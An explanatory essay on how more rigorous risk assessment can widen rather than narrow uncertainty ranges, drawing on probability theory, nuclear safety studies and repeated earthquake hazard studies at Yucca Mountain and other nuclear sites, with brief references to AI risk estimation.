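# Why more rigorous AI risk assessment may widen uncertainty, and how to act anyway

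## What a range of uncertainty states, and what it means for it to widen

In 1996 seismologists published a preliminary estimate of how strongly earthquakes might shake Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the US government planned to bury its nuclear waste. A larger and more formal study followed. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) applied the same measure to both studies and found that the later one's range for slow, one-second shaking was more than twice as wide.

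Risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers, climate scientists and regulators have done it for decades, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too. A more careful assessment often gives a more precise answer, but sometimes it gives a wider range than the rough estimate it replaces. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the range was supposed to express.

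### From a single number to a range

The simplest answer an analyst can give is a single number, called a point estimate, but it doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives failure counts from American nuclear plants. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. Division gives failure rates of 0.42% for the valves and 0.28% for the generators, but the generators' rate is known much more precisely. A standard statistical calculation from those counts gives a 90% probability that the valves' true failure rate is between about 0.15% and 1%, and the same probability that the generators' is between 0.25% and 0.32%.

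Such a calculation rests on a distribution, which spreads probability over all the values the unknown quantity might have. An interval is a stretch of the distribution, usually with a percentage attached. A fractile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, and the 50th fractile is the median. In another example from the NRC slides, the median of a failure rate is 4.6 in 100,000 and the 95th fractile is 7.8 in 100,000. The analyst thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 4.6 in 100,000 as below it, and is very confident that it is below 7.8 in 100,000. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by their probability, and a few very high values can pull it well above the median. An assessment's stated range is the interval or distribution it publishes.

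### Ignorance and randomness

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why a prediction can be uncertain. Someone has seen only three of the die's six faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything. If all the hidden faces are blank, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6. If all of them have stars, it is 4/6. If they resemble the visible ones, it is 1/3. (Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.)

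Not knowing what is on the hidden faces is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which evidence could in principle reduce. The tumbling of the die is aleatory variability, which analysts treat as random within a given model. Turning over one hidden face narrows the range of possible chances of rolling a star, to between 2/6 and 4/6 if the face has a star and to between 1/6 and 3/6 if it is blank. Once all the faces are visible, the range is a single number, but the result of the next roll is still random.

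There is a standard formula for dividing the two, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, set out for physicists who use machine learning. With y for the outcome and θ for whatever is unknown about the model, it runs:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The aleatory part, E[Var(y | θ)], is the scatter that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the possible values of θ. The epistemic part, Var(E[y | θ]), is the amount by which the prediction shifts as θ changes. For the die, suppose each hidden face independently has a one-in-three chance of a star, and count a star as 1 and a blank as 0. The variance of a single roll is then 0.222, and ignorance about the faces contributes only 0.019 of it, about 8%. Over a thousand rolls of the same die, the luck mostly cancels out, and ignorance about the faces accounts for about 99% of the variance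 in the average. The hidden faces therefore matter much more to a casino that will use the die all year than to a gambler who throws it once.

Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance depends on the model. As Haußmann and colleagues point out, a die roll is deterministic for anyone with enough information about the throw, although in quantum physics, as with radioactive decay, no extra detail would help. The NRC slides give the example of a crack spreading in a weld, which depends on local conditions such as the copper content and the shape of the flaw. An analyst can reasonably treat those conditions as chance for a weld picked at random, but for one particular weld they are facts that somebody could measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more critical of the distinction, arguing that machine learning researchers use the two terms for more concepts than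 they can cover and have measured "epistemic uncertainty" by several different mathematical quantities. This matters when comparing two ranges, because an analyst who reclassifies some variation from chance to ignorance will publish a wider epistemic range even though nobody's knowledge has changed.

### Wider, higher, or less well known

A wider range in a new assessment does not by itself show that the danger has grown or that scientists know less than they thought, though readers tend to conclude one or the other.

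A stated range covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into it. The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters, about the model itself, and about completeness, which concerns whatever the analysis leaves out, such as sabotage or design errors. Nuclear analysts routinely express parameter uncertainty as a distribution, but they need only describe model uncertainty, without quantifying it. A published range can therefore be narrow even when the largest uncertainties are described only in the accompanying text. In *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, MacGillivray (2020) cites the flawed safety measures at the Fukushima nuclear plant as one consequence of failing to account for the full range of uncertainty.

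Siu, Karydas and Temple quantified model uncertainty in a 1992 study that the NRC slides summarise. They compared the predictions of a formula for how fast fire travels along electrical cables with experiments. Real fires spread faster than the formula predicted, by a factor with a median of about 15 and a 90% range from 3.8 to 57. An analyst who had trusted the formula would have published a single speed, perhaps with a narrow band for measurement error in the inputs. After the comparison, the central estimate is about 15 times higher and the range is much wider, but the analyst knows more than before, including that the formula is badly biased.

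In that example the range, the central estimate and the state of knowledge all changed together, but they don't have to. Someone who assumes that the die's hidden faces match the visible ones will report a chance of 1/3. A colleague who questions that assumption may keep 1/3 as a best guess but report a range from 1/6 to 4/6. The colleague's range is wider, even though both people have the same central estimate and have seen the same faces. The colleague has made a small model expansion, which means including hypotheses or mechanisms that an earlier assessment left out.

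Knowledge can also shrink while the stated range stays the same. Haußmann and colleagues describe what happens when people apply a machine-learning model to data unlike the data it learned from. The old evidence no longer fully applies to the new cases, so the user knows less about them. Whether the model's error bars widen to reflect this depends on the method that produced them, and most methods are reliable only when the new data resemble the old.

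### Calibration and deep uncertainty

Whether a range is wide enough is a question of calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the range. A forecaster who gives a hundred 90% intervals is well calibrated if about ninety of them contain the true value. Most people do a lot worse. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes this kind of overconfidence as a common finding, and Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author, in an online essay, put the usual hit rate for 90% intervals at 40% to 60%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a person whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time would have to make them about 2.4 times as wide to correct the overconfidence.

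Widening a range also makes it less informative. In an example from Mandelkern and a co-author, an estimate that the United Kingdom has between 1 million and 1 billion people is certainly right but uninformative. An estimate of 60 to 80 million is much more useful, though it has a real risk of being wrong. A forecaster could be right every time just by giving very wide ranges, so a wider range is not automatically better.

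Haußmann and colleagues explain that the percentage on an interval can mean two things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated datasets, would produce intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time. A 95% credible interval is one that the analyst believes has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given these data and some prior assumptions. With plenty of data and a sound model, the two intervals are nearly the same. With few data or a faulty model, 95% credible intervals can miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

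Checking calibration requires many cases with known outcomes, and there are none for the gravest risks. Lohn hopes that AI catastrophes will remain too rare for anyone to find out which way of expressing uncertainty about them is more accurate.

It is also sometimes unclear what the range should be a range of. RAND's guide *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term deep uncertainty where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) draw a similar contrast between a fair die, where a player knows every outcome and its probability, and general-purpose AI, which people can adapt to tasks its makers never planned for. They note that it was easy to foresee that someone would trick a code-writing system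 into producing malware. But before the system was in wide use, it was far from clear what probability to attach to that. Where the disagreement is about values, more data may not help, since two parties can accept the same distribution of outcomes and still want different things done.

### Why the width matters to a decision

Ranges enter decisions about AI mainly through evaluations and safety cases. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A precise test result can leave the range for the larger risk almost unchanged. For example, Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations, but experts don't know how far real leaders would defer to such advice.

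Engineers commonly design nuclear plants for the mean estimate of earthquake shaking or for the 84th percentile, and both tend to rise as the range of estimates widens. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas write that larger uncertainty generally leads to a more expensive design, a more complicated safety case, or the acceptance of more risk.

The mean rises because of an asymmetry. Estimates of rare dangers often span factors of ten, so analysts tend to describe them with a lognormal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. In such a distribution a value ten times the median is as likely as a value one tenth of it, but the two do not balance in an average. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05. For a lognormal distribution as a whole,

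mean = median × exp(s² / 2)

where s is the spread, the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Suppose that the median estimate of some yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens as the spread grows and the median stays put, with all risks expressed per 10,000.

| Spread s | 5th fractile | Median | 95th fractile | Mean | Where the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.13 | 60th fractile |
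| 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 5.2 | 1.65 | 69th fractile |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 27 | 7.4 | 84th fractile |

If a regulator allows a mean risk of up to 5 in 10,000, the system with s = 1 passes and the system with s = 2 fails. A regulator who looked only at the median, which is the same for both, would see no difference between them.

The mean is worth looking at because, for a single event, averaging over the possible values of an unknown probability gives the overall probability of the event. An analyst who thinks the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 should put the chance of an accident this year at about 1 in 2,000. Lowering the smaller estimate, even to zero, cannot bring the average below half of the larger one.

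The formula is only a rough guide. In the thirty earthquake studies that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared, s was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For a true lognormal, that would put the mean 5% to 20% above the median, and most of the studies did cluster around 20%. But the ratio of mean to median tracked the width of the range only moderately well, since a few extreme models can raise the mean on their own, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas consider the ratio a sign of skew more than of uncertainty. A wider range also doesn't always mean a higher mean. If new evidence fixes the mean at 1.65 in 10,000 while s goes from 1 to 2, the median has to fall to about 0.22 in 10,000. The mean can even fall if the range widens because analysts have taken a reassuring hypothesis seriously.

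The Yucca Mountain range widened under closer study, but the range narrowed at most of the other sites in the same comparison where scientists had repeated the work. Does more rigorous assessment tend to widen ranges, and if so, under what conditions? What should a decision-maker do if the ranges stay wide?

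## What probability theory says about learning that widens a range

According to probability theory, someone who reasons consistently and has listed every possibility should expect new evidence, on average, to narrow a range or leave it unchanged, though a particular result can still widen it. If careful study keeps widening the ranges in some field, the people producing them probably started with ranges that were too narrow, left out possibilities, or were not using single probabilities.

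### Evidence narrows a range on average

The formula that divides ignorance from chance also applies to learning. Let θ be an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, and let D be evidence that an analyst is about to collect. The law of total variance then reads:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | D)] + Var(E[θ | D])

The left side is the variance today. The first term on the right is the variance that will remain after the analyst sees the evidence, averaged over all the results the analyst thinks possible. The last term measures how far the evidence is likely to move the best estimate. This term is also a variance, so it cannot be negative, and the average remaining variance therefore cannot be larger than today's.

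Suppose an engineer thinks a type of valve has a 90% chance of having a low failure rate and a 10% chance of having a high one. If we set the gap between the two rates to 1, the variance of the failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The engineer then inspects a valve for a hairline crack, which appears with probability 0.1 if the rate is low and 0.9 if it is high.

| Result | Probability of the result | Chance of the high rate afterwards | Variance afterwards |
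|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 0.18 | 50% | 0.25 |
| No crack | 0.82 | 1.2% | 0.012 |
| Average over both | | 10% | 0.055 |

Finding a crack nearly triples the variance, but the average variance over both possible results falls from 0.09 to about 0.055. If the engineer inspects a second valve and finds another crack, the chance of the high rate rises to 90% and the variance returns to 0.09. The range widens temporarily as the engineer moves from one fairly confident belief to the opposite one.

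An inspection result that widens the range can also be the one that improves the decision. Suppose keeping the valves would cost $10 million if the failure rate is high, and replacing them costs $2 million. Without an inspection, the engineer keeps them, at an expected cost of $1 million. With an inspection, the engineer replaces them if there is a crack, and the expected cost falls to $460,000. All of the saving comes from finding a crack, which widens the range, because a clean valve does not change the decision. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, using free information improves the expected outcome. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* starts from this result.

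Anyone who expects rigour to widen their range on average should therefore widen it now. Suppose an analyst publishes a variance of 0.09 but thinks a thorough study is equally likely to end at 0.25 or 0.09. The average of those is 0.17, so the analyst's variance should already be at least 0.17, and higher if the study is also likely to move the best estimate.

However, the law averages over the analyst's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the valves have the high failure rate, a crack will appear 90% of the time, so an engineer who starts out confident of the low rate will usually see the range widen. One widened range is therefore no sign of bad reasoning, though a long run of them across many separate assessments is more suspicious.

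The law is also about variance, and a published interval can behave differently. Suppose the engineer starts with a 4% chance of the high rate instead of 10%. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it contains only the low rate. There is about a 13% chance that a crack appears, which would raise the chance of the high rate to 27% and widen the interval to include both rates. If no crack appears, the interval stays the same, so it can only widen, even though the variance still falls on average. Analysts who report only intervals may therefore be right to expect them to widen, especially if there is a small chance of something serious just outside the interval.

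### Possibilities that nobody had listed

Ordinary Bayesian updating can rule possibilities out but never add any. A possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors had not conceived that the water could spread the disease, so updating their existing beliefs would not have led them to that possibility.

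Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for what to do when the list grows. Probability moves to the new possibility from all of the old ones in proportion, so that the old ones keep their odds relative to each other. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the valve engineer learns of a form of corrosion that would put the failure rate five gaps above the low rate, and gives it a 10% chance. The probability of the low rate drops from 90% to 81%, and that of the high rate from 10% to 9%. Without anyone inspecting another valve, the variance rises from 0.09 to 2.24, about 25 times as much.

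Model expansion does not always widen a range. If the old variance is V and the new hypothesis has weight w and lies a distance d from the old mean, then under the proportional rule:

new variance = (1 − w)V + w(1 − w)d²

The variance grows only if d² is larger than V/(1 − w). For small weights, this means the new hypothesis must be at least a little more than one standard deviation from the old mean. If the engineer gave the same 10% to a hypothesis exactly at the old mean, the variance would fall to 0.081.

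In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book about reasoning with an incomplete list of possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the proportional rule fails whenever the new possibility bears on the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely, even relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends. Similarly, if corrosion would explain cracks that an engineer had attributed to a high failure rate, the odds between the old hypotheses should change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original model so that a discovery can also eliminate possibilities that had seemed open, which is another way for it to narrow a range.

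People can expect to make discoveries of this kind, but they can't plan for a specific one, because that would require having already thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson represent this expectation with a "subjective catch-all", an abstract entry on the list that stands for whatever the person suspects is missing. They apply it to solar radiation management, a proposed technique for countering global warming. A policymaker might prefer to use the technique under every outcome anyone has described and still decide against it, because the catch-all looks bad enough to outweigh the rest. In Karni and Vierø's (2016) theory, people also hold beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they can't yet imagine.

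With a catch-all on the list, a discovery mostly splits up a possibility that was already there, and the law of total variance applies again. The difficulty is choosing w and d for a hypothesis that nobody can describe. A field's past record is some guide to w, since it shows how often earlier assessments missed a mechanism, but it is a weaker guide to d.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

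One possibility that most assessments leave off the list is that the assessment itself contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the condition that its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, the full probability is:

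P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues knew of no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments contain errors, so they used proxies. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital studies imply that staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and transcription errors. These figures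 suggest that one in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance that a risk assessment contains some mistake. They are weaker evidence about mistakes big enough to overturn a conclusion, because rounding errors rarely do that.

An argument can go wrong in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from its temperature and the way it conducts heat, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In each case, the analysts could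 have refined their inputs indefinitely without finding the problem.

More detailed work has more places to go wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, more than a million times the risk the physicists calculated.

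The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. So a serious flaw in a safety argument doesn't have to mean that there is much danger. The case also shows how hard it is to estimate P(X | ¬A), as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If an analyst can only say that this term is between one in a million and one in ten, and P(¬A) is one in a thousand, then a report's estimate of one in a billion becomes a range from two in a billion to one in 10,000.

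Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But when the original estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. For an estimate of 10%, a small chance of error makes hardly any difference.

Further work can shrink this kind of uncertainty. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider rested on three arguments. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, as a dangerous black hole would have to. The third was that even if both of those arguments failed, the long lives of dense stars ruled out rapid growth. If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are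 flawed is one in a billion. If the arguments share a theory, they are not fully independent, and the chance is higher.

### Sets of probabilities that widen whatever happens

Some analysts think that a single probability is more precise than thin evidence justifies, so they use a set of probabilities and state the range from the lowest to the highest. New evidence can widen this range no matter what it turns out to be, an effect called dilation.

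Pedersen and Wheeler give the example of a fair coin tossed twice. The chance of heads is exactly 1/2 on each toss, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability that both tosses land heads could therefore be anything from 0, if the second always differs from the first, to 1/2, if it always matches.

Now you learn that the second toss was heads, and you want to know about the first. By the definition of conditional probability, you divide the probability of two heads by the probability of heads on the second toss:

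P(first heads | second heads) = P(both heads) / (1/2)

As the numerator ranges from 0 to 1/2, the answer ranges from 0 to 1, so your estimate for the first toss has gone from exactly 1/2 to no information at all. The same would have happened if the second toss had been tails.

Every probability in the set obeys the law of total variance, even though the range has widened. The set is like a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities. After seeing the second toss, the member who believes that the tosses always match becomes certain that the first was heads, and the member who believes that they always differ becomes certain that it was tails. No member is less certain than before. The range is wide because the members now disagree, whereas before the second toss they all gave the same answer.

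Critics take dilation as a reason to reject sets of probabilities. They ask whether you should pay somebody not to tell you the result of an experiment that is bound to make your estimate worse. The philosopher James Joyce defends sets. Elga, who disagrees with him, quotes his view in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that imprecise probabilities are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On Joyce's view, the wide range is correct because you have received evidence without knowing what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* adds that the upper and lower bounds leave out part of what a person believes. In the coin example, the bounds are 0 and 1 after either result, but the sets behind them are mirror images. A member of the set that assigns a probability of 0.8 after heads assigns 0.2 after tails.

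Pedersen and Wheeler defend sets in a different way. They build on the first systematic study of dilation, published in 1993, in which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved that dilation requires the set to leave open how the evidence is related to the question. The evidence must count against the event at the bottom of the new range and in favour of it at the top. If you know that the evidence and the event are independent, there is no dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most startling examples in the literature, including ones from Joyce and from the critic Roger White, depend on an equivocation, because they describe events that seem independent and then use a set of probabilities that allows those events to interact.

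That seems to me the more useful reply for risk assessment, since it tells an analyst what to look for.

 A gauge that somebody may have wired backwards will dilate an engineer's range whatever it reads, and the solution is to test the gauge.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that anyone who rules out dilation, and who accepts that fair coins exist, has to give up ranges of probability entirely. Analysts who keep ranges can still change how they handle the set of probabilities. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) attaches weights to the probabilities in the set, which effectively removes dilation at the highest level of the model. In the coin example, equal weights would give an average of 1/2 both before and after the second toss. Analysts can also choose a different updating rule, since Bayesian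 conditioning is only one option for sets. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that whether a range dilates or contracts can depend on the rule, and that each rule relies on its own assumption about how the missing information came to be missing.

Dilation is also a short-run effect. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, by Stewart and Nielsen, recounts how researchers have contrasted it with the tendency of different people's probabilities to converge as evidence accumulates. Someone who could watch many pairs of tosses would soon learn how the second toss depends on the first, and the range would close. For a disaster that happens once, there may be no repeated observations to learn from. Decision rules address how to choose when the set of probabilities stays wide.

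### When a range narrows around the wrong answer

Evidence can also make a range narrower while moving it away from the truth. Climate researchers named this negative learning in 2008. Suppose the valve engineer's crack detector is dead. Two clean readings still cut the engineer's estimated chance of the high rate from 10% to about 0.14%, and the variance from 0.09 to 0.0014, although the engineer has learned nothing. When somebody discovers the fault, the engineer has to widen the range again, and the wider range is better.

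Something similar happened with the ozone layer. By the early 1980s scientists had measured many of the relevant reactions between gases more precisely, and their models predicted that emissions at the 1980 level would eventually destroy only 2% to 4% of total ozone. The models generally left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which scientists assumed were too slow to matter. Scientists then discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which those reactions helped to explain.

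The researchers also simulated negative learning, using a standard model of the economy and the climate. They gave an imaginary planet a feedback that amplified warming once the temperature had risen by 1°C. The planet's scientists updated their beliefs every decade using a model that lacked this feedback. In three of the four cases tried, their range for climate sensitivity narrowed around values that were too high, because they misattributed the extra warming. Their forecasts of future temperatures were still too low, and the errors in their hundred-year forecasts grew as they collected more data. As a result, society cut emissions too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. The law of total variance doesn't rule out this kind of error, because it assumes that the truth is among the possibilities being considered.

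### Telling the causes apart

An assessor who is faced with a widened range can start by rerunning the calculation with one change at a time. For the valves, let the new evidence be a crack and the new hypothesis be corrosion, and suppose that corrosion produces cracks with probability 0.9. The variances are:

| | Without the crack | With the crack |
|---|---|---|
| Original two hypotheses | 0.09 | 0.25 |
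| Corrosion added | 2.24 | 4.81 |

The top row gives the effect of the evidence alone, and the left column gives the effect of the longer list alone. Most of the widening here comes from the list. The two effects do not add up to the total, because the crack matters much more once corrosion is a possibility. Publishing all four numbers is therefore better than dividing the increase between the two causes.

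If the evidence alone widens the range, the assessor should check whether the opposite result would have narrowed it. A clean valve would have narrowed the engineer's range, so that widening was ordinary learning. If every possible result would have widened the range, the cause is dilation, and the assessor needs to find out how the evidence relates to the hazard.

The calculation has a separate term for doubt about the argument. Setting P(¬A), the probability that the argument is unsound, to zero shows how much of the range comes from that doubt. Checks by an independent team should shrink the term, but they will do little to reveal a missing mechanism if both teams use the same list of hypotheses.

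These reruns won't reveal negative learning, because the range may be narrow and seem sound. Only comparing forecasts with what happened can reveal it. The forecasts should all be made the same length of time in advance, since a forecast for a fixed date gets easier as the date approaches. For disasters too rare to check directly, Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common ones. They also recommend having a "red" team try to demonstrate the risk while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. If forecast errors keep growing while the stated range keeps shrinking, the model is probably missing something, and the range should be wider than the model implies.

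## Repeated earthquake hazard studies at nuclear sites

Engineers have estimated the earthquake hazard at some nuclear sites two or three times, usually with more data or a more formal procedure each time. After the extra work, the stated range of uncertainty was wider at Yucca Mountain but narrower in Switzerland, though the Swiss regulator rejected part of the study that narrowed it. Some of the new studies also raised or lowered the central estimate, often for a different reason from the one that changed the range's width.

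### How a hazard study works

A probabilistic seismic hazard study estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed any given level. Analysts first identify the earthquake sources, which are known faults and wider zones where earthquakes happen on unmapped faults, and estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. They then use a ground-motion model to predict how strongly an earthquake of a given size and distance will shake hard rock at the site. Because soil can strengthen or weaken the shaking, they finish with a site response step that converts shaking in the rock into shaking at the surface.

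Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, gives the standard formula for combining the sources with the ground-motion model:

E(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) P(shaking > a | m, r) dm dr

E(a) is the yearly frequency of shaking above level a. For each source i, νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes, and fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) are the distributions of their magnitudes and distances. The last factor is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than a.

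Suppose a site has one nearby fault, which produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake every 1,000 years on average. The ground-motion model gives a median shaking of 0.2 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Shaking from similar earthquakes varies around that median, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural logarithms. About 12% of these earthquakes will shake the site at more than 0.4 g, so this happens about once in 8,100 years. Shaking above 0.8 g happens about once in 96,000 years. A hazard curve plots these frequencies against the level of shaking.

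The hazard curve already includes aleatory variability, which is the scatter between similar earthquakes. Epistemic uncertainty arises because experts disagree about the inputs. One geologist may think the fault slips every 3,000 years, and a different ground-motion model may give a median of 0.3 g. Analysts put these alternatives into a logic tree, a branching set of weighted models, and calculate a separate curve for each path through it.

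| Earthquake every | Median shaking | Shaking exceeds 0.4 g once in | Shaking exceeded once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.2 g | 8,100 years | 0.43 g |
| 3,000 years | 0.2 g | 24,000 years | 0.27 g |
| 1,000 years | 0.3 g | 3,200 years | 0.65 g |
| 3,000 years | 0.3 g | 9,500 years | 0.41 g |

Real trees have far more than four paths. One Swiss team's tree was so large that the project had to trim it before running the calculation. Analysts publish the mean of all the curves and several fractiles, such as the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th.

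There are two ways to measure the width of the result. The third column of the table gives a range of frequencies for one level of shaking, and the last column gives a range of shaking for one frequency. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas used the second. They fitted a lognormal distribution to the published fractiles of shaking and used its standard deviation in natural logarithms as the spread. The 95th fractile is about twice the 5th when the spread is 0.2, and about five times the 5th when it is 0.5.

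### Two studies that agreed on the median

In the late 1980s, the government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Both consulted many experts and took uncertainty seriously. Yet their estimates differed by a factor of ten at the frequencies that matter most for reactor safety, according to Stamatakos (2017), in *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

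C. Allin Cornell, the engineer who developed the basic method in 1968, compared the two studies in 1992. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, he found that the median curves for a given site were broadly similar, but the Livermore fractiles were further apart, which made the Livermore mean much higher.

A modest difference in width can have this effect because hazard curves are steep. On logarithmic axes, the curves that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas examined had slopes between 1.5 and 3.5. With a slope of 2.5, shaking twice as strong is nearly six times as rare, and a spread of 0.5 in shaking becomes a spread of 1.25 in frequency. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean frequency is then about 2.2 times the median. With a spread of 0.9 in shaking, the mean is nearly 13 times the median. Two teams with these different spreads could therefore agree on the median frequency but report means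 that differ by a factor of almost six.

Livermore's revised estimates, published in 1994, implied a spread of 0.9 for peak acceleration at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and about 1.2 for one-second shaking, the slow kind that affects tall or flexible structures most. Both figures are for shaking expected once in 10,000 years, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas put them at roughly double the average for the studies they compared. A 2014 study of the same plant gave a much narrower range.

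As a stopgap for studies with poorly constrained uncertainty, Cornell suggested multiplying their median by a mean-to-median ratio borrowed from better-constrained studies. The longer-term response was the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published guidelines in 1997 for consulting experts and for how analysts should combine their views. Studies range from Level 1, a simple study by a small team, to Level 4, which involves many interacting experts or teams. The committee recommended only Levels 3 and 4 for nuclear facilities.

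In a Level 4 study, each expert or team builds a logic tree, and a facilitator combines the trees, usually with equal weights. In a Level 3 study, the experts debate until they have a single tree. Either way, the tree is meant to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", not only the experts' preferred models. A panel of peer reviewers follows the work from the start.

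According to Stamatakos, the only confirmation that a study has captured that range comes from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the panel's endorsement. Both are checks on how people reached their answer. If the whole field shared a mistake, an expert group could pass them and still publish a range that was too narrow, too wide or centred in the wrong place.

### Yucca Mountain

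The US Department of Energy's main study of Yucca Mountain, completed in 1998, was the first at Level 4. Six teams of experts described the earthquake sources, and seven individual experts estimated the ground motion. The work took three years and involved several dozen people. For one-second shaking expected once in 10,000 years, the spread was about 0.2 in the preliminary study of 1996 and about 0.5 in the Level 4 study.

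Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think the spread probably increased because the Level 4 study treated epistemic uncertainty more comprehensively, though they don't know why the first figure, 0.2, was so low. That figure is among the lowest in their collection, while the Level 4 study's 0.5 is typical for a nuclear site.

Stamatakos reports that most of the uncertainty came from the range of possibilities that each expert allowed for, and less from differences between experts. This suggests that the range did not widen mainly because more experts were involved. The ground-motion estimates also contributed more uncertainty than the earthquake sources did.

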